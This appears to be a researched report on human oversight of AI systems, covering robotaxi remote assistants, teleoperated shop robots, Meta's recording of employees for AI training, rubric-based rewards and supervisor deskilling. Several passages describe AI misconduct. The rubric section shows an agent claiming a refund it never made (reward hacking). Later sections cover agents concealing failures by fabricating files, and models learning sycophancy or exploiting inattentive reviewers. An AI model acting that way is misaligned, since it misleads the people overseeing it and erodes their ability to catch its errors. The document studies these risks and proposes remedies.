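The companies wrote these letters to Senator Markey, a critic who could call for regulation and then did. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, to investigate. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The companies therefore had good reason to present their staff as advisers with little influence. Admissions that invite criticism, such as Waymo's overseas staffing and Tesla's direct control, are more believable than general assurances of safety.

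Markey's office was also arguing a position, and it treats the refusals as evidence that the companies are hiding how much their vehicles depend on people. It may be right, but a company could also want to keep a low rate of human assistance secret from competitors.

Waymo cites an outside audit of its programme by TÜV SÜD, a certification company. The auditors visited a site and checked training and practice against an industry standard that defines remote assistance. Aurora says it led the effort to write those definitions. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its stated procedures, but Waymo's letter includes no results on how often assistants answer correctly.

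### Which companies say they train on the answers

Of the seven companies, only Motional clearly describes the staff's input as training data. Its letter says that path plans reviewed by people "can become high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help over time.

The other letters are vaguer. Aurora reviews recorded sessions for "product enhancements", and Nuro keeps logs for "continuous improvement". May Mobility records its assistants' screens for "training purposes", but its examples involve training people. Waymo uses recordings of real events to train its assistants. It says software improvements have reduced requests, but doesn't say whether the assistants' answers contributed. Tesla and Zoox describe using their logs for audits and safety reviews.

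The other six may still train on the input. Markey asked how companies log remote assistance for safety analysis, but none of his 14 questions was about training models. If a company trains on the answers, their form will limit what the model can learn. A "No" about a school bus is essentially a label that someone attached during live work, and if it was wrong, the model would learn the error unless a reviewer caught it.

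### Shop robots in Japan, watched from Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of convenience stores. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes a report by the news site Rest of World that the company had put robots in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops since 2022. Workers at its partner in Manila, Astro Robotics, monitored the robots day and night. If a robot dropped a can, a worker put on a virtual-reality headset and used joysticks to help recover it.

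In late 2023, Astro Robotics had just over 30 people controlling robots in Japan, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023). A Slashdot post puts the workforce at about 60 and says they step in about 4 per cent of the time. Each worker manages up to 50 robots, according to a Rest of World report cited in Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*.

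Sixty people working 40 hours a week would put about 14 on duty at any time. If each of the 300 shops has one robot, that makes about 21 robots per person on duty, roughly half of Waymo's ratio. Dividing 300 shops by all 60 employees gives five each, which is not comparable with Waymo's figure.

The 4 per cent could refer to time, tasks or items. If it means time, a person watching 50 robots would have an average of two needing help at any moment, too many to control with one pair of joysticks. It more likely means tasks or items, unless one person rarely watches as many as 50 robots. If so, the workload also depends on how long each recovery takes, and picking up a can remotely probably takes longer than answering a yes-or-no question.

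According to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, Telexistence announced in June 2025 that it passes data from these takeovers to Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π\*0.6. Each recovery therefore also serves as training data, as in HG-DAgger. When announcing a partnership with Seven-Eleven Japan, Telexistence described its restocking robot, Ghost, as part of a "large-scale data collection platform". It plans to use data from shops to develop humanoid robots that perceive, plan and move with a single system.

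The published figures do not show whether this training has reduced the need for people. That would require comparing takeover rates before and after a model update, on similar shelves and products. The workforce has roughly doubled since 2023, but that may be because Telexistence installed more robots.

### Risk decisions made by remote staff and by the company

Waymo's disclosures are detailed enough to show who decides what.

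| Decision | Remote assistant's part | Company's part |
|---|---|---|
| When a car asks for help | None | Sets this in the car's software |
| What to answer | Makes the judgement | Designs the tools and trains the assistant |
| Whether the car acts on the answer | None | Sets how the car accepts or rejects advice |
| What happens after a collision | Event Response Team deals with police, riders and towing | Sets the procedures |
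| How many people are on duty | Can log out when tired | Sets staffing |
| Whether to suspend service | None described | Decides, as in the blackout |

The company therefore does most of the risk manager's work. Tesla's operators have somewhat more discretion because they can request direct control, but the car's software must grant it and limits the speed. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can withdraw robotaxis from service if too few assistants are available, which would be a sensible precaution against a surge like the one in San Francisco.

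Waymo withdraws a remote assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training before they return to live work. Retraining addresses the individual's error, but the company also decides how much can depend on one assistant's answer. It could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Each such request would occupy two people, and other cars would wait longer during a surge in requests.

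## Reports on employees and experts whose work becomes training data

Waymo assistants who answer requests from cars and workers in Manila who recover dropped cans help with part of a job that a machine is already doing. Companies building AI agents for office work also want examples of people doing that work themselves. In 2026 Meta recorded its own employees at their computers, while other AI companies paid outside professionals to teach models their jobs. Journalists have documented both practices, partly from leaked memos and recordings, but outsiders cannot tell how much either has improved a model.

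### Meta's recordings of office work

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally took screenshots. Meta wanted its models to get better at tasks like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. An AI researcher at the company told colleagues they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

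A snapshot and the click that follows it form a training pair for behaviour cloning, with the screen as the state and the click as the action. The method's difficulty in recovering from mistakes probably carries over too. If an agent fills in the wrong form, the recordings it was trained on may include few examples of anyone correcting that mistake, though employees do sometimes open the wrong menu and back out of it.

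In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger aim, in which agents would "primarily do the work" while staff would "direct, review and help them improve". The agents would learn from the moments when people felt the need to intervene. That would be learning from deployment, whereas recordings of people doing their own work are demonstrations. The recorded employees are coaches only in the sense that Meta meant their work to change a model. The two kinds of training data probably overlapped, since Meta was also urging staff to use agents for coding and other tasks, even if this slowed them down at first.

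### The missing opt-out and the petition

One employee asked how to opt out. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth replied, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gmail was among the approved apps, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work.

Bosworth also said the project had completed a privacy review. The organisers of a staff petition questioned this and demanded that Meta stop collecting the data altogether (*Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, shared online by reasonableklout). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training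 their replacements.

Meta had about 80,000 employees worldwide before its layoffs in May, so just over 2 per cent of them signed the petition. The share among the US staff whom Meta recorded must have been higher. Signing a petition against an employer that is about to lay people off takes courage, so the count probably understates the opposition. Other workers ignored the software's permission requests or disabled it, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information.

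On 2 June Meta began letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026), a Reuters reprint, adds that the company had reduced the software's drain on laptop batteries. Staff had also complained that the software caused their home internet usage to spike. Shopifreaks reports that Meta would now summarise activity rather than capture exact keystrokes. This protects passwords better but may remove some of the detail about keyboard shortcuts that Meta had said it needed.

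### Exposure and suspension

Later that month Meta found that it had left the data open to its own workforce. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes an internal security notice about "employee data across 45,000 hive tables" (tables in a company database). The tables included private conversations, the full text of prompts, and data about people and their performance. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that staff discovered the problem on 18 June and that a first attempt to fix it failed. Meta then suspended the programme.

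The petitioners had warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure" a month earlier. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but Bosworth acknowledged that the company had not met the standards in its privacy review. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place and that nobody from outside had broken in.

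The exposure is also hard to reconcile with what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in leaked audio. According to The News' *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*, he said the content contained no identifying information. A private conversation can reveal who is speaking even after names are removed, and a performance record is of little use unless it is linked to a person.

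In September Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. Bosworth had not explained what would happen to the recordings already collected.

### Conflicting accounts of how Meta used the data

In the leaked audio, Zuckerberg said Meta was using the recordings to "feed a very large amount of content into the AI model". Yet by September the company had not explained how it used them, or whether it had trained any model on them. Both accounts could be accurate if Zuckerberg was describing a plan. Bosworth's story about the misplaced data shows that researchers had at least started processing it. Some experimental training is therefore plausible, but no public evidence shows that a released model was trained on the recordings.

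Bosworth also told the interviewer that the programme had gathered too many similar examples, and that "variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing". He said this was why Meta offered wider opt-outs, including an "infinite pause", a couple of weeks after launch. The June memo, which came about six weeks after the announcement, limited each pause to 30 minutes and cited employees' concerns about privacy, battery life and control. Bosworth's technical point is sound, and active learning is meant to address the same problem, but the backlash better explains the timing of the opt-outs.

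Reporters saw the memos and the security notice, and Meta's spokespeople confirmed the main points, so the programme's existence and terms are well established. The number of outlets covering it is weaker evidence than it seems, because many relied on the same Reuters reports. To find out whether the recordings helped, Meta would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the recordings and one without, and test both on the same computer tasks. Journalists could report the result only if Meta had run this experiment and someone disclosed what it found.

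### Experts hired to teach models

AI companies also buy this kind of teaching. Mercor, a start-up that sells them training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That averages about $133 each a day, which would be a good rate for two hours' work ($67 an hour) but a poor one for a professional working eight ($17 an hour). The total is Mercor's own figure, and the average doesn't show any difference in pay between, say, a doctor and a bookkeeper.

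Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, describes reports that OpenAI, through the company Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs and told them to remove confidential material first. The contractor agrees to share the files, but the former employer and its clients may not have agreed, and the contractor has to judge what they would consider confidential.

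Meta has also used its own engineers. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* reports that about 6,500 people work in Meta's Applied AI unit, many of them moved there against their will. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, estimated that one in five or six Meta engineers might be labelling data full time. The Next Web article cites his estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of engineers on core teams were transferred, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* later put the share at 20 to 30 per cent for product and infrastructure teams.

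Zuckerberg argued that employees make better teachers than hired contractors because models learn from "watching really smart people do things". This is plausible for difficult programming but less convincing for using dropdown menus, where a wide range of ordinary users might provide more of the variety Bosworth wanted.

Expert trainers can supply several kinds of material. The table uses the shop's lamp refund as an example.

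| Material | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp after five weeks | The model attempts it |
| Worked solution | The steps and messages a good support worker would choose | The model imitates it |
| Rubric | A list of what a good answer must do, with points | Software scores the model's attempts |
| Practice environment | A copy of the shop's order system with invented customers | The agent acts in it, and software checks the outcome |

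Writing this material takes far more skill than labelling a message "damaged item". Like labelling, though, it happens apart from live work, whereas coaching happens while an agent is serving customers.

### From rubric to reward signal

A rubric is a scoring guide. If a former returns manager writes one for the lamp task and the model produces three replies, another language model checks each reply against each line of the rubric.

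| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the exemption for damaged goods | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refunds the right order | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells the customer when the money will arrive | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Promises a free lamp as well | −3 | No | Yes | No |
| Total | | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Dividing by the 10 points available gives rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0. One common training method compares each reward with the group's average, here about 0.53. Reply A is 0.37 above the average, B is 0.17 above and C is 0.53 below. Training therefore makes replies like A and B more likely, with a stronger effect for A, and makes replies like C less likely.

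In RLHF, a rater who saw B and C would choose B, and the record would not show that B had promised a free lamp. If both replies were wrong, the rater could still choose one, as with Airbnb's pairs of drafts, whereas both would score 0 under the rubric. The reward model has no fixed zero, because its formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. With a rubric, the expert decides what scores 0 and what earns each point, and software can apply those rules to thousands of attempts without consulting the expert again.

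The scores depend heavily on which items the expert lists and how many points each is worth. If the expert deducted 1 point instead of 3 for promising a free lamp, A and B would tie. Anything missing from the list goes unscored, so a reply that made the correct refund but insulted the customer would still earn 0.9. If the grading model is given only the text, an agent could earn 4 points by writing "I have refunded your lamp" without issuing the refund, which would be reward hacking.

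A practice environment makes that trick harder. The trainers build a working copy of the order system, let the agent issue a refund in it, and have a program check that the right order shows exactly one payment of the right amount. The agent can fail thousands of times without touching a real account. Jon Markman, a Forbes contributor quoted by The Next Web, argues that every leading AI company is scrambling for such environments and good training data. The environments still have to imitate people, which Cursor's developers consider much harder than imitating a computer. If a simulated customer accepted every explanation, the agent would learn little about dealing with angry customers.

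### Directing agents or losing the job

Employers argue that agents need examples of office work to learn it, and that employees will then move on to directing the agents. The first claim is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the examples have to come from compulsory recording.

So far, events at Meta give little support to the second part. In May the company laid off 10 per cent of its workforce and transferred 7,000 people to AI projects, according to The Star's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026). Some of those people trained models instead of directing agents, and Zuckerberg later said Meta would try to find them new roles.

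The recordings almost certainly did not cause the May layoffs, because Meta had announced the programme only a month earlier and was already planning the cuts. It was also looking for savings while it prepared to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure that year. But employees had some reason to worry about further cuts. The Pragmatic Engineer, citing Reuters, reports that Meta planned much larger AI-related job cuts and then dropped them. These reports are evidence of what managers intended, but to measure how many jobs the recordings could eliminate, researchers would need to know which tasks the resulting agents could do and what Meta would otherwise have done with its staff.

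A separate complaint is that employees are paid once for their work, while a model trained on a recording of it could repeat the work long after they have left. According to WIRED, one Meta engineer wrote that taking screen contents for training without consent amounted to exploitation. Mercor's contractors at least know that they are selling their expertise to AI companies, and can weigh the fee against the risk to their profession. But refusing does little to protect an individual if others in the same profession accept.

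### Rules on recording employees

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law does not limit surveillance of workers, and that state laws require at most that employers tell workers about it in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said European law would probably prohibit Meta's programme. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and Italy bans electronic monitoring of productivity. De Stefano also expected the programme to violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

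Meta did not use the software on its European staff, but privacy lawyers warned that it could still collect those employees' data, for example if an American employee's screen showed a conversation with a colleague in Dublin.

For US staff, the most specific limits were Meta's own promises to use the data only to train models and never for performance reviews. A company can usually change such promises more easily than a law or a union contract. Data suppliers add another risk. The Next Web (2026) reported that a breach at Mercor in April led Meta to freeze some of its data work.

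According to an analysis published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, workers can push back by acting together to use their legal rights. Meta's employees won the 30-minute pause and the exemptions after weeks of protest, but the recording stopped only when the company exposed the data.

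## Studies of attention, approval and skill loss in supervisors

Meta wanted AI agents to do most of the work while its staff directed and corrected them. That plan depends on people continuing to notice mistakes. Researchers studied this ability in pilots, plant operators and doctors long before AI agents existed. Their experiments show that people often follow wrong advice from a machine. The evidence that working with AI erodes skill is weaker. The claim that training on inattentive approvals produces systems that encourage inattention is mostly inference.

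### Bainbridge's irony of automation

*Ironies of automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and that both jobs get harder as the automation improves. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This skill deteriorates without use, and operators of automated plants seldom use it. Operators also need practice and feedback to build up the knowledge for diagnosing faults, and automation takes away both.

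Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display. Waymo's cars and Sirius-Fleet's robots likewise request help automatically.

The half-hour limit applies less obviously to someone supervising a coding agent, who may have too much to read rather than too little. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them.

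Boredom and overload can both reduce situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is going on. Bainbridge observed that operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to learn what the plant was doing. Waymo's remote assistants answer within seconds, but they need to know much less to answer a question about a school bus.

Casner and colleagues studied skill loss in pilots in 2014. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results: automation left the pilots' manual skills largely intact, but it weakened their situation awareness and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, and their minds wandered more. Other aviation research has found that manual skills decline too. For people who supervise office software, the thinking skills matter more than the manual ones.

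### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias has the clearest experimental support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

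| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm compared with working unaided. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

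An AI system can also mislead people by flagging nothing. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. A supervisor may similarly miss problems when an agent reports that everything went well.

A randomised trial tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Despite this training, those who received language-model suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

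Steering a model well is also difficult. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed good answers, but the trial did not establish which.

Some combinations of person and machine work well despite these weaknesses. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a person can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image. Checking a diagnosis, or an agent's 12-hour programming task, can require much of the same reasoning as doing the work. This explanation fits the results,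 but the trials did not test it.

### Approval fatigue

People who have approved many requests may stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of this approval fatigue but do not measure it. The nearest measurement they cite comes from medicine, where Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined how workload and repeated alerts affected clinicians' responses to software warnings.

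Ignoring requests can often be a reasonable habit. Sánchez reports that about 88 per cent of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model were false alarms, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would usually have been right. The share of harmless requests from an AI agent may be even higher. If 99 of every 100 are harmless, someone who approves them all is almost always right and learns nothing from experience about the danger of the other one.

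Logs of silent approvals, such as the one He and colleagues recorded, cannot show whether people approved because they were tired or because they had read carefully. Researchers could test this better by placing the same harmful request early in some sessions and late in others, blocking it from taking effect, and comparing how often people reject it in each position.

### Falling detection rates at four Polish centres

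The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after, on days when it was off. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the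 software.

Unassisted detection fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, raising the total number of examinations from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the busier schedule could have left doctors more tired or with less time. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do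 not capture.

The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3 per cent, which was also below the original 28.4 per cent, though not significantly after adjustment. If the doctors had only got worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have matched or exceeded the original. A change in workload or patients would explain why both later rates were low. So would doctors becoming less careful in all examinations, with the software making up part of the loss when they used it.

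The largest drop, 12.1 points, occurred at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel might have revealed such a change, but the study has none.

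Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues object that detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the averages work out to only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. Responding to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

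### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. The Japanese study involved 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

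| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before its introduction, then on AI-free days | Before its introduction, then after its removal | In rooms without AI, over three years |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Change in unassisted detection | Down from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

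Experienced doctors in Norway had a detection rate of 28.3 per cent before using AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The adjusted confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent. Inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Their improvement over the starting rate was not significant after adjustment, and some of them performed few examinations in the last phase.

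Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, noting that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Japanese result counts somewhat against this explanation, because AI remained in use at the centre throughout. But three years of extra experience could have hidden a small loss, and neither follow-up randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. A large and lasting loss of skill now looks less likely than it did after the Polish study, but a smaller or temporary one remains possible.

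Evidence about other jobs is more speculative. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents help with computer-based work. Loss of workers' skills and oversight ability made up 21.3 per cent of their final collection, which also included some real incidents. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but the percentage reflects what the model wrote and doesn't measure how often workers lose skills.

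### How tired approval could become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak oversight can reinforce itself. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, and the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. The supervisor then has even less reason to look closely. This can happen without the developer intending it. The table gives the evidence for each step.

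| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Long use of AI makes supervisors less attentive or less skilled | Studies of vigilance and pilots; conflicting results from colonoscopy | Supported in some other jobs, inferred for AI agents |
| Inattentive supervisors approve more bad work | Radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, but the experiment did not vary fatigue | Partly inferred |
| Developers train on approvals | Cursor trains on accepted suggestions, and T-Tech on workers' approvals and rejections | Established at some companies |
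| Training favours whatever wins approval | Meta's chatbots learned to say goodbye, and user ratings may have contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy | Established for user reactions, inferred for tired approvals |
| The resulting output makes supervisors less attentive | People take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy | Inferred |

An invented example shows how the middle of the loop could work. Suppose an agent can present its work as a detailed plan that lists its doubts, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or as a short, confident summary, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Attentive supervisors approve whatever is right and reject whatever is wrong, so they approve 90 per cent of the plans and 80 per cent of the summaries, and training favours the plans.

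Tired supervisors catch half of the errors in the plans, because the listed doubts point to them, but only a tenth of the errors in the summaries. They approve 95 per cent of the plans and 98 per cent of the summaries, so training on their approvals favours the summaries, even though these are wrong twice as often. If the company pools everyone's verdicts, the summaries have the higher approval rate once tired supervisors give more than about 77 per cent of the verdicts.

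The effect occurs only if how closely people check the agent's work depends on how the agent presents it. Supervisors who approved everything would reward both styles of presentation equally, which would weaken the training signal from attentive supervisors but not reverse it. An experiment could test this by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested supervisors and another on approvals from tired ones, then measuring how many errors fresh supervisors miss in each copy's work.

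Mitchell and colleagues also describe a more serious possibility, that an agent learns which failures people are unlikely to inspect. They cite tests in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. These tests show that agents can mislead the people they report to, but it is a further inference that training on approvals from tired reviewers would teach agents to exploit moments when nobody is looking.

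Inattention can also reduce supervision without changing how the agent works. T-Tech's software uses workers' approvals to learn when it can act alone, so workers who approve proposals unread would cause it to send them fewer to review. This loop has fewer steps than the one Mitchell and colleagues describe, so it may be the more immediate risk.

### Objections to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent asks permission to act, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. They also cite users' reports that their attention fades, and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The brain study is the weakest part of the reply because, as Margondai and colleagues note, it had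 only 54 participants and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis.

Margondai and colleagues also cite evidence that people adapt. In reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, calculators improved students' problem-solving, but calculators seldom make mistakes that students have to catch. The rising interruption rate among Claude Code users shows that people change how they supervise, but not that they catch more errors. This evidence therefore counts more against claims of general mental decline than against the narrower claim that people miss a machine's mistakes.

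Others argue that better explanations, logs and interfaces will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that a tired person may not use an explanation well, that a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface fixes a shift that is too long. The ParallelPilot experiment supports part of this reply, because developers became much better at noticing when an agent needed them but not significantly better at redirecting it. The Swedish screening trial supports the case for better tools by showing that a well-designed division of work can improve results while reducing human effort. Better tools seem most promising where people can check each result quickly.

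The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI systems more closely with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that current rules still require oversight, and that systems trained on people's preferences inherit those people's inattention. This is persuasive for systems in use now, but better alignment could reduce harm even if supervisors got worse at catching errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 actions and people catch 80 per cent, leaving 20. If a better agent makes 10 errors in the same number of actions and complacent supervisors catch only 20 per cent, 8 remain. Those errors might be more damaging, however, so fewer errors would not necessarily mean less harm.

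Mitchell and colleagues add that developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from other models, which weakens people's ability to correct a system. This trend also weakens the loop they propose, because approvals from tired supervisors cannot distort training that does not use human approvals.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's output can reduce automation bias. At the shop, a support worker would note whether the lamp customer should get a refund before the agent's draft appeared. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which interventions that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI, but users may dislike such systems. Recording a judgement takes time, so a company might require it only for large refunds and a random sample of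 the rest. These judgements would also be better training data than ordinary approvals because the draft had not influenced them.

Companies could also plant errors to see whether supervisors catch them. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of prohibited items into X-rays of bags. If the supervisor is overseeing an AI agent, the system would have to block the planted action even if someone approved it, and remove the approval from the training data. Scoring a supervisor fairly takes many planted errors. If a supervisor catches 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 58 to 92 per cent. A monthly test of that size could not reliably distinguish a good supervisor from a mediocre one.

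Breaks and rotation address fatigue directly, and the law already limits airline pilots' duty hours. But each new supervisor needs time to learn the current situation, as in the control rooms Bainbridge described. If supervisors change every 30 minutes and each needs 15 minutes to catch up, every half-hour of supervision takes 45 minutes of staff time. Short turns therefore suit self-contained questions, such as those Waymo's assistants answer, better than long programming tasks in which earlier steps matter.

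Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Yet the Polish doctors already worked without AI in 47 per cent of their examinations after its introduction. If AI did cause the decline, ordinary work on AI-free days was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on missed growths might work better, but this has to be tested in a separate trial.

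Mitchell and colleagues want developers to break the loop between approval and training by auditing approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. A second reviewer who did not know the first verdict could recheck a random sample, and the company could exclude from training any approvals from sessions in which people missed many errors. Airbnb and T-Tech have each tried part of this. Airbnb discarded unreliable annotations, and T-Tech had annotators recheck workers' rejections, although the loop depends on bad approvals. Neither company tested for fatigue.

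A cheaper audit would flag supervisors whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such an audit is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews, and that supervisors may learn to satisfy the measure. A supervisor who knows that the company times each review can leave a request open for a minute and then approve it unread.
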